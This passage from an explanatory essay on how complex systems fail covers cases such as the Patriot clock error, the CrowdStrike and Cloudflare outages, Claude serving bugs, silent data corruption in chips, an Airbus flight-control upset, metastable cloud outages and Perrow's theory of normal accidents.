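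Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, found that programmers had tried to improve the conversion when they adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles. They wrote a more accurate routine but did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the result was off by the full 0.3433 seconds. The incomplete repair had made the old rounding error dangerous. A test soon after start-up would not have revealed the problem, because the two conversions agree closely while the clock reading is small.

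The Patriot's designers also had not expected it to run for long periods. They had built it to defend Europe against aircraft while moving often and operating for only a few hours in one place. The accident resembles Ariane 5's in that both systems' software relied on assumptions made for earlier conditions.

Two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot system's range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system loses its target at 50 per cent. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.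 The Israelis had noticed the shift because they used data recorders, which American commanders had declined to use for fear that a recorder might shut the system down.

Even with a correct clock, the battery might not have stopped this Scud. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the project manager's claim of success against 70 per cent of Scuds. The clock fault explains why the battery did not fire, but nobody can say how many of the 28 soldiers would have lived if it had fired.

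### Data the program could not handle

The security company CrowdStrike sells software that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The company frequently sends out data files that define what the software looks for. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed the computers that received it. Millions of Windows devices were affected, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024).

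CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of the program released that February. A definition file listed 21 inputs for a new type of detection rule, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months, because every rule of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the program never needed to read that input. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required the program to compare that input with a particular value. The program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 without checking that the item existed. The program ran in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, where an invalid memory read stops the whole computer.

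CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st position. A stress test used a rule designed to match every possible value, which avoided the one operation that would have failed. A separate validator approved the new file before release because it checked the file against the definition that listed 21 inputs, but neither the file nor the definition described what the program actually did.

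CrowdStrike also released such files to customers without trying them on a small group first, a practice it has since changed. It describes them as configuration data, not code, and many companies are less careful with data. The distinction gave no protection because the program's behaviour depended on both.

A data file also caused the outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its software for detecting automated visitors loads a list of "features", the traits that a machine-learning model uses to classify a request. Engineers had limited the list to 200 features so that the program could reserve memory in advance. About 60 were in use, so the limit must have seemed high enough.

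As Cloudflare (2025) explains, that morning its engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that built the list asked for every column belonging to a table of a given name, but did not say in which database. Before the change, it could see only one copy of the table. Afterwards it also saw an underlying copy, and the list filled up with duplicates until it exceeded 200. (Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size. Since twice 60 is only 120, the file must have held more than the 60 features in use, or the duplication went further than doubling.)

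The limit worked, and the program detected that the list was too long and signalled an error. But the programmer had written the next instruction as if no error could occur there, so the program stopped, and visitors to many sites saw an error page. Traffic was mostly back to normal about three hours later.

The cause was hard to find because the failure came and went. A new list went out every five minutes, and it was bad only when the query had run on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which did not depend on Cloudflare's network, happened to go down at the same time.

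Some customers were still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero. Those who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors, and the wrong scores may well have been harder for them to recognise than an error page. Cloudflare has since said that it will check the files it generates as strictly as files from its users.

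### When wrong answers look normal

Users of an AI model often cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from a fault, whereas a motorist can tell at once that a fuel pump has rejected a card. The model gives different answers to the same question, and some are poor even when there is no fault. There is also no exact specification to compare an answer with.

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models intermittently made the models' answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to complain in early August, but the company struggled to distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* traces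 the faults to the routing of requests, a misconfiguration that corrupted output, and the compiling of code for the machines. In its worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.

A made-up example shows why a small fault of this kind is hard to see. Suppose users normally rate 10 per cent of answers as bad, and a fault raises this to 50 per cent for the requests it affects. If it affects 1 per cent of requests, the overall share of bad ratings rises from 10 to 10.4 per cent. In a sample of a thousand ratings, chance alone would move the figure by about one percentage point, so it would take more than 20,000 ratings to be reasonably sure of the change. If the fault affects 16 per cent of requests, the share rises to 16.4 per cent, and a thousand ratings are more than enough.

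The pattern of failures is more confusing when several faults occur at once and when the equipment varies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs its models on three hardware platforms, so two people with the same complaint might have met different faults, or none. Anthropic was still learning how far the problem extended after it began to investigate. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models on 12 September.

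Users also could not tell whether a fault or a deliberate cutback had lowered quality. Anthropic felt obliged to state that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. In April 2026, after further complaints, this time about its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic published another postmortem. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

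### Mistakes in the code that handles errors

To learn which kinds of mistake do the most damage, researchers have to count them across many failures. The best-known attempt is *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), by Yuan, Luo and colleagues. They studied a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five programs that store or process data, most of which run across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They called 48 of these failures catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost service or data.

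In 92 per cent of the 48 catastrophic failures, the software detected and signalled a problem that need not have been fatal, but the code that received the signal handled it wrongly. In 35 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the mistake was elementary. The handler shut down far more than necessary, contained only a programmer's note to finish it later, or did nothing except perhaps write a line in a log. In a further 23 per cent, any test that ran the handler would have exposed the mistake. Simple tests of error-handling code could therefore have prevented 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures, or about 28. The tests would not have needed a large installation, since three computers or fewer were enough to reproduce almost all of the 198 failures.

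The 58 per cent partly reflects hindsight, because the right test is easy to write once a failure has shown which of a large program's thousands of handlers to run. The 92 per cent may be lower for simpler software. Most of the programs studied were built to survive ordinary faults such as a broken disk, so the failures that remain are likely to be ones in which this protection itself went wrong.

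Later work supports the general point, though with less data. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that many, and perhaps most, errors in operational software are in the routines that handle errors. This is an experienced investigator's judgement rather than a count. Leveson suggests writing those routines first, so that they get the most use during development. The Cloudflare outage fits the pattern very well, but the CrowdStrike crash and the Patriot failure do not. CrowdStrike's program had no check that could have signalled a problem, and the Patriot's software accepted the wrong time as valid, so better tests of error handlers would not have found either fault.

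Leveson holds that most software-related losses come from flawed requirements, and she and Turner called the Therac-25 accidents "fairly unique" in involving coding errors. The findings of Yuan and colleagues seem to contradict this view, but they studied data systems, where the harm is an outage or lost records, while Leveson mostly investigates physical accidents. They might also classify the same mistake differently. An empty error handler is a coding mistake if the specification defined how to handle the error, and a missing requirement if it did not.

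Correcting faults one at a time may leave in place the conditions that produced them. AECL claimed that its planned changes after Tyler would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", but within four months a different fault caused the overdose at Yakima. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) describes a large software company that had treated its defects as separate incidents to close. The company then used AI to help classify past defects by the human error behind them, and gave the results to its developers. The density of defects fell afterwards, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the feedback caused the drop.

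Researchers know less about the conditions that activate faults than about the faults themselves. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (Feinbube, Tröger and Polze, 2016) reviewed 156 papers on the causes of software failure. Many dealt only with defects in source code, and models of the conditions that activate a defect were rare. A list of common coding mistakes might have led a tester to the one-byte counter in the Therac-25, but it would not have led anyone to test what happened when an operator corrected a prescription in under 8 seconds, or when a Patriot battery was left on for four days.

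## What happens when the hardware itself gives wrong answers?

The Therac-25 and the Patriot system gave wrong results on computers that were working properly. Programmers looking for a fault usually assume that a chip carries out every instruction correctly until it breaks, and that the program then crashes or hangs, so that somebody notices. Engineers call the second part of this assumption *fail-stop*. The rule that shut down Ariane 5's processors was meant to enforce it, so that a faulty unit would stop sending data instead of sending plausible but wrong numbers.

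The assumption saves a lot of work, because wrong results usually do come from the code, and doing every calculation twice to catch a bad chip takes a lot of extra time and energy. But according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, neither part of the assumption holds today. A passing particle can change a number in memory, a defect can spoil an occasional calculation, and a damaged part can send out a signal that different receivers read differently, all without stopping the program.

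### A nose-down movement in smooth air

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The crew diverted to Tampa.

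AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue traced the movement to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), said that a version of the computer called ELAC B was vulnerable when it ran the software standard L104, and that in the worst case the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to restore the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight, which took about three hours' work per aircraft. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the work.

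A high-energy particle that passes through a chip can leave enough electric charge to flip a bit, as in the turnstile's stored count. Engineers call this a *single-event upset*. It does the chip no lasting damage, and its effect depends on which bit changes. In an eight-bit number, flipping the lowest bit turns 5 into 4, while flipping the highest turns it into 133.

Software can keep a number from doing harm after a particle hits a chip and corrupts it. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how the developers of the Airbus A380's landing gear system, including Daniels, kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program restored it from another. Airliners also typically use memory that corrects its own errors, although this does not protect numbers inside the processor. The main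 defence is to have several channels do the same calculation and outvote any that disagrees.

A new software release can therefore expose an existing weakness in the hardware. If the release adds a value that has no spare copies and that no other channel checks, an upset that used to be harmless may now move the elevator. Daniels suspects that L104 contained a new function of this kind, but this is a guess, because Airbus has not published the details. The alert describes L104 as supporting "Safety Beyond Standard", so Airbus apparently intended the release it withdrew to make the aircraft safer.

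The evidence that the Sun was responsible is weak. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, point out that radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. It rose sharply on 11 November, briefly reaching almost ten times the normal level. Thousands of aircraft were still flying with L104 that day, yet Airbus's alert seventeen days later mentions only one upset. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, gives a cosmic ray as the more plausible cause. The space physicist Matthew Owens notes in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) that cosmic rays come from outside the solar system and arrive constantly.

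The involvement of any particle is also an inference. According to SIDC, Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a single-event upset. An upset leaves no mark on the chip, so elimination may be the best method available, but it would give the wrong answer if the real cause wasn't among the scenarios tested. The BEA's notice says the movement probably happened during a switch from one ELAC to the other, which could point to a different fault or be a consequence of the upset. Three passengers who are suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that the airline knew of a "reoccurring autopilot glitch" involving these computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. If the fault did recur, it would be harder to attribute to stray particles.

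In a preliminary report published on 29 January 2026, the NTSB listed the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's own assessment. The investigation was continuing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which the European aviation regulator issued on 8 July, keeps the ban on L104 and allows airlines to install later standards as well as L103+. It still describes a malfunction of the computer only as a possible contributing factor.

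Engineers can sometimes remove such a weakness without knowing what triggered it. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart were enough to make the flight control software push the nose down. Airbus changed how the software processed these readings. The cause of the spikes is less clear. SIDC writes that the Australian investigators considered a particle an extremely unlikely cause, while Astronomy reports that they thought it possible.

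### Chips that sometimes calculate wrongly

Unlike a particle strike, which is momentary, a defect in a chip can cause errors repeatedly. Manufacturers rarely test a chip for more than several minutes, because longer tests cost too much, and some defective chips pass. When a program on such a chip finishes normally but gives a wrong result with no sign of an error, the failure is called *silent data corruption*.

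Mitra and colleagues estimate from Google's machines that about 5,000 chips per million have a defect that factory tests missed or that developed early in use. The industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. The estimate of 5,000 is rough because Google based it on chips it had replaced, most of which nobody had fully diagnosed. The estimate of 1,000 comes from further testing and is more likely to be too low, since no test covers everything a chip may have to do.

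In tests on two of these platforms, the median bad processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the figures work out as follows:

100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100 bad chips

100 × 24 hours × 820,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 2 wrong outputs per day of continuous checking

This is a rough guide because the total depends on the average rate, while the study gives the median. A few very bad chips could push the total far above two. Ordinary programs may also trigger errors more or less often than tests do. However, Google got a similar median, 916,000, when it added checks to thousands of real training jobs on AI chips it knew were defective.

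Even two wrong outputs a day can cause serious problems. If one of them is a security key, people may lose access to everything that depends on it. In a program that runs on many machines, one bad chip can spoil the work of the others.

Finding a defective chip is slow. The symptom may appear billions of clock cycles after the error, and specialists can take several months to work out whether the code or the chip is at fault. On one of Google's platforms, testing before the machines went into service caught only 12 per cent of the defective ones. Google caught most of the rest by running further tests on machines already in service and by investigating suspicious events such as crashes.

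Google sends fewer than 10 per cent of the defective chips it detects back to their makers for analysis. The makers found no fault in 36 per cent of the returned chips, but some of these may still have been defective, because the makers often cannot run Google's full programs and so may never recreate the conditions that triggered the error. Others probably were healthy, because Google sometimes returned a whole group of chips when it could not tell which one was bad. Another 29 per cent of the returned chips failed tests that they had passed when new, which suggests that they had deteriorated since. Google chose which chips to send, so these percentages may not apply to defective chips in general.

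The usual check for these defects is to run a program and compare its final answer with one from a healthy machine. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) instead inserts checks into the program itself, mainly by repeating individual instructions and comparing the two results. A defective chip often does not make the same mistake both times, because the result also depends on what else is going on in the chip. This helps to explain why the defects are so hard to catch.

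In one simulated processor, a fault makes a number appear ready before it has arrived from memory. When a program multiplies that number by another, the processor uses zero in place of the missing number. When the program repeats the multiplication a moment later, the number has arrived and the answer is right. The difference between the two answers reveals the fault.

Vavelidou and colleagues tried the method on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be defective, and their tests detected faults in 100 of them. The new checks detected 39 per cent more defective servers than the final-answer checks in the same programs. Only one of the servers they analysed made errors in tests of a single instruction. The others made errors only in longer sequences, in some cases entire programs, so nearly all of them would have passed a short test of each instruction. The method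 cannot detect a chip that always makes the same mistake with the same inputs. It is also unclear how many of the other servers were defective, so the study does not show what share of defective chips the new checks find.

### When receivers disagree

Computers can also disagree when all of them are healthy. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* defines a *Byzantine fault* as one that presents different symptoms to different observers. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan of attack when some may be traitors who send conflicting messages.

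On 13 May 2008, NASA was loading fuel for the Space Shuttle mission STS-124 when one of the Shuttle's four control computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, a second one disagreed as well. While engineers were looking for the cause, the last two disagreed with each other, which left no majority. The cause was a cracked diode in a separate box that sent data to all four computers over a shared cable. The computers and the links between them had no faults.

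A diode normally lets current through in one direction. The crack left a gap between two pieces of conducting material, so the diode acted as a capacitor, a part that charges gradually. As a result, the signal at the start of each message built up slowly instead of jumping to full strength. A digital receiver treats a voltage above some threshold as a 1, and the threshold varies slightly between receivers. In a hypothetical case where a weak pulse reaches 2.0 volts, a receiver with a threshold of 1.9 volts reads a 1 and a receiver with a threshold of 2.1 volts misses it, even though both are working within their tolerances. The bad messages went out 25 times a second, so the computers had many chances to disagree.

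Voting works only if the computers start from the same data, and adding more of them would not have helped. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, writes that single faults on the Shuttle's data cables had split the four computers several times before. In one case, in a laboratory more than 25 years earlier, a technician had fitted the wrong resistor at the end of a cable. Signals reflected from that end and formed a standing wave, which is strong at some points along the cable and weak at others. Two computers happened to be connected at strong points and two at weak ones, so they split two against two.

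### Connections that nobody had listed

Engineers who go through a design part by part will probably ask what happens if a diode stops conducting, but Driscoll doubts that many would ask what happens if it turns into a capacitor. Designers often dismiss such failures because they have never seen them, but their experience is too short to justify this. Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a career has spent less than 5,000 hours working hands-on with real systems, while safety requirements often allow only one failure in 10 million to a billion hours.

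Some of Driscoll's other cases involve connections that would not appear on a circuit diagram. One military system had three redundant sets of electronics in separate aluminium trays inside one strong enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and sharp pieces of its plastic case went through the other two trays and disabled their electronics.

In another military computer, one subroutine vanished from memory, but only if the machine had restarted at certain temperatures. The memory needed electrical refreshing many times a second to keep its contents. The data sheet gave a default rate of 50 times a second, which was fast enough, so the programmer left the setting alone. But according to a later page, signals on some of the memory's address lines set the rate at the end of a restart. Temperature affected the timing of the restart, and some combinations of signals switched the refreshing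 off. Running code also refreshed it, so most of the program survived because it ran at least 40 times a second, but the subroutine that vanished ran less often.

Sound can also connect parts that designers think of as separate. In 2022 Raymond Chen, a software engineer at Microsoft, retold a colleague's story from the days of Windows XP. A large computer maker had found that playing the music video of Janet Jackson's "Rhythm Nation" crashed some of its laptops, some competitors' laptops, and even a nearby laptop that wasn't playing the video. All these machines used a model of hard disk that naturally vibrated at a frequency in the song. A public catalogue of security vulnerabilities now lists the problem as CVE-2022-38392, because anyone who plays the song close to an affected laptop could crash it.

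The story is second-hand, and Chen does not name the maker, so it is hard to tell how many laptops were at risk. A diagram of a laptop would show the speaker and the disk as separate devices, without showing that sound can travel between them. The maker added a filter that removed the frequency from whatever the laptop played, but this did not protect the laptop from the same song played through another speaker.

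## How do small disturbances grow into large failures?

A song that crashes a laptop affects only nearby machines, but engineers connect thousands of machines in a large computer service. When one server stops, others take over its work, and users retry their failed requests. Both responses usually help, but they also add load to the remaining servers, and the extra load can turn the loss of a few machines into a worldwide outage.

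### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for most of a day. Tsai's *Microsoft Outage* (2026) includes a press report that some doctors could not send patients updates about changes to their medication.

Connections to Exchange pass through a large group of servers that Microsoft calls the network gateway. In July Microsoft had released a Windows fix only for these servers, and it contained a fault involving a *lock*, which lets only one of a server's processor cores use some shared data at a time while the others wait. Under heavy load, so many cores competed for the lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that Microsoft had run its load tests mainly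 on weaker machines, which had fewer cores competing for the lock. The fault therefore stayed dormant for more than three months, and the newest servers were the most vulnerable to it.

Microsoft's final account, *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, lists three conditions that together triggered the fault. Maintenance had reduced the gateway's capacity, traffic from the chat and video service Teams had moved onto it, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* puts the lost capacity at nearly 14 per cent. If total traffic stays the same, each remaining server then carries about 16 per cent more than usual (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16). Teams had switched automatically from another gateway about 15 hours earlier, during the North American evening, and nothing went wrong until offices there were busy the next day.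 According to Microsoft, the gateway could normally have handled all three conditions at once.

The final report corrects an interim account of 15 November, which attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before. Microsoft had in fact planned the maintenance that reduced capacity. It presumably judged that the remaining servers were enough, and without the fault they would have been. The company's first public explanation, given while it was still restoring service, had blamed a problem from a network capacity upgrade that had surfaced after a recent change to the network.

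When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic controls sent that server's users to working servers, which brought those servers closer to the load that triggered the fault. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) reconstructs the spread from broadband providers' traffic data. Traffic dropped first in Santiago and Chicago, at about 17:33 UTC. Eight minutes later the failure had reached most of North America, and by 17:52 it had spread to India, Brazil and London. An hour after the collapse began, Exchange traffic was down 84 per cent, and within two hours more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

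Microsoft divides its network into partitions meant to contain a failure in one region. They did not contain this one, and according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the interim report gave no reason. Teams and several other services moved to different gateways and mostly kept working, but Exchange was too large to move.

Engineers normally undo a bad change by restoring the previous version or switching off the new feature. Microsoft's tools for this could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so its engineers had to write an update that returned the affected part of Windows to its earlier state. The automated recovery system did not help because Microsoft had not designed it for so many servers failing at once. When servers restarted, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they stopped again.

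The engineers began installing the update at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, often on half or more of a region's servers at a time. Smaller batches would probably have failed here, although they are usually safer in case an update has a fault of its own. If a tenth of the servers had returned while connection attempts were 68 per cent above normal, the highest level that Infoblox measured, each server would have received about 17 times its usual number of attempts (1.68 ÷ 0.10).

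Microsoft and Infoblox give different lengths for the outage. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives Microsoft's figures, which run from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, almost 24 hours. Infoblox counts nearly 18 hours, from the collapse in traffic at 17:35 to the first signs of recovery at about 11:20 on 13 November.

### An overload that sustains itself

Infoblox calls the outage a *metastable failure*, an overload that sustains itself after the event that triggered it has passed. The term comes from a 2021 paper by Nathan Bronson and colleagues, who based their examples on failures at Facebook. They argue that the root cause is the feedback loop that keeps the failure going rather than the trigger, because many triggers can start the same loop.

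A hypothetical service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. If a user's program gets no answer in time, it tries again, up to three attempts in all. Normally almost every first attempt succeeds, so retries add very few requests.

Then a fault takes out a fifth of the servers for ten minutes, which cuts capacity to 800 requests a second. Requests now arrive faster than the service can answer them. A queue builds up, and users' programs time out before the servers reach their requests. The servers still process these abandoned requests. Suppose this wasted work limits the service to 600 useful answers a second for as long as it is overloaded, even after the missing servers return.

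Let p be the chance that any one attempt fails. A request fails for good only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of p³. The number of requests that eventually succeed must equal the useful output:

900(1 − p³) = 600

p³ = 1/3, so p ≈ 0.69

About 69 per cent of attempts fail. Each request leads to one attempt, then a second if the first fails (probability p), and a third if both fail (probability p²). The total load is therefore:

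900(1 + p + p²) ≈ 900 × (1 + 0.693 + 0.481) ≈ 1,960 attempts a second

When the missing servers return, the service can again handle 1,000 attempts a second, but it is receiving almost twice that many. It stays overloaded even though people are making no more requests than before.

The loop depends on both the retries and the wasted work. If programs tried only once, the load would fall back to 900 requests a second and the service would recover when its servers did. If the service wasted no work, it would answer 1,000 requests a second while only 900 new ones arrived, so the failures would die out. Allowing one retry instead of two would not be enough, because the load would still settle at about 1,420. On the same assumptions, operators would have to cut new requests to about 640 a second to end the overload, for instance by rejecting some of them, even though the service could have run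 safely for years at 900.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, a 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues, describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, drawn from companies' published incident reports. Retries helped to sustain more than half of them. The paper also attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failure. Companies choose which incidents to write up, so these figures do not show how common such failures are overall.

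The loop can also work by reducing capacity. Many services keep recent answers in a fast store called a cache, so they seldom need to query a slower database. If the cache answers 90 per cent of requests and then loses its contents, the database receives ten times its usual load. It may respond so slowly that requests expire before their answers reach the cache, which then stays empty.

The Microsoft outage only partly fits the definition. Exchange stayed down overnight even though the daily peak had passed and Teams traffic had left the gateway. Infoblox found that responses remained about 73 per cent below normal while users' devices kept trying to connect. But the servers that failed again after restarting still had the July fault, so it is unclear whether the waiting traffic alone could have kept healthy servers down. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway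 Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), the interim report attributed the extra load to rerouting, not to an overall rise in traffic. This may be compatible with the 68 per cent rise in connection attempts, because rerouting could have spread the failure before many devices had any reason to retry.

### When protection spreads the damage

Like Microsoft's rerouting, the programs that caused a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, on 20 October 2025 were a safety measure. Amazon traced the outage to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into network addresses. These addresses change as machines are added and removed, so Amazon had automated the updates. One program wrote lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor,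 applied the plans independently, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true by the time it applied the plan. A second Enactor had meanwhile applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old plan, and the second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan because it was many versions out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

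This was a race condition, like the one in the Therac-25. Deleting old plans is harmless if nothing is using them, and a slow Enactor is harmless if nothing else changes in the meantime. The race was possible only because Amazon ran several Enactors to make the system more reliable.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but AWS took about 14 hours to recover. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost the regular confirmations that each server was available. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that attempts expired before finishing and had to restart, much as in the made-up service. Later, automated health checks removed machines from service because their network settings had not yet arrived, which reduced capacity further until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

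A partial failure can do more damage to a system than a complete one. On 5 October 2026, a network fault disrupted some of the connections between databases and a service that assigns jobs at GitHub, a site where programmers store and test code. The site Network Incidents explains that calls over the bad connections waited until they timed out instead of failing immediately. They piled up until the service ran out of memory. Its jobs then moved to a healthy region, which also began to have problems. If the connections had failed completely, the calls might have ended at once instead of accumulating.

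### Growth without a broken part

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed so much from side to side under the crowds, although nothing had broken. Arup, the engineering firm that designed it, traced the swaying to the way people walk. A walker pushes slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. These pushes largely cancel out in a crowd on firm ground, but on a moving deck people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which on average pushes the deck further in the direction it is already moving.

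Arup's tests showed that the sideways force from each walker grew in proportion to the speed of the deck, v. In a simplified form, N walkers push with a force of kNv, where k is a constant, while the bridge's natural damping resists with a force of cv. The net push is:

(kN − c)v

The sway dies away if kN is less than c, but if kN is greater, the sway grows and makes people push harder. In a test on one span, the movement stayed small until about 160 people were walking and then increased rapidly. A trial with 100 people would have suggested that the bridge was fine. Arup installed dozens of dampers, which raise c, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

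Researchers still disagree about one part of this explanation. Arup thought that walkers fell into step with the bridge and so with one another. Igor Belykh and colleagues argued in 2021 that the sway can start to grow before anyone is in step, because each person's balancing movements already add energy. Either way, the bridge differs from an overloaded service because the sway stopped when people stopped walking, whereas users' devices kept trying to reach Exchange all night.

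*Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems* (Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan, 2020) uses the term *emergent failure* for cases like the bridge, in which the whole system fails although none of its component systems do. It separates failures whose causes someone could have predicted from those whose causes were unimaginable. This distinction depends on whose knowledge is considered. Japanese researchers had described in 1993 how crowds made a footbridge sway sideways, but the design codes of the time did not cover the effect.

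Naghshbandi and colleagues examine the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to US regulators, an investment fund had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As prices fell, high-speed traders repeatedly traded the same contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Its rule relied on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Later accounts dispute how much the program contributed to the crash.

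### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents of this kind are "normal" in some systems, by which he meant that they are inevitable because of how the system is built, not that they are frequent. He started from the Three Mile Island accident and classified systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes, so operators have no time to work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow held that several small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw.

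Perrow gave two further reasons why these failures are hard to prevent. First, safety devices add parts and connections, which create more ways for failures to combine, as Amazon's Enactors did. Second, tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for discussion, while complex systems need people on the spot to use their own judgement. Perrow thought that no organisation could do both, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

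A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They found that US aircraft carriers had a strict hierarchy, but when flying became busy, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant knowledge, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The crews trained constantly and checked one another's work. If the Berkeley group was right, an organisation can switch between central and local control as conditions change, which Perrow had ruled out.

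In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, although the absence of any accidental detonation or war had seemed to favour the Berkeley group. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At one in Wisconsin, bad wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed aircraft before an officer stopped them.

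Sagan's evidence favours Perrow's theory, though it also includes cases of people catching errors in time, as the Berkeley group would expect. Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow did not say how to measure complexity or coupling, or how often accidents should occur, so a long safe record does not count against his theory. The Berkeley group chose organisations to study because they were doing well, so it could not show that less successful ones lacked the same habits.

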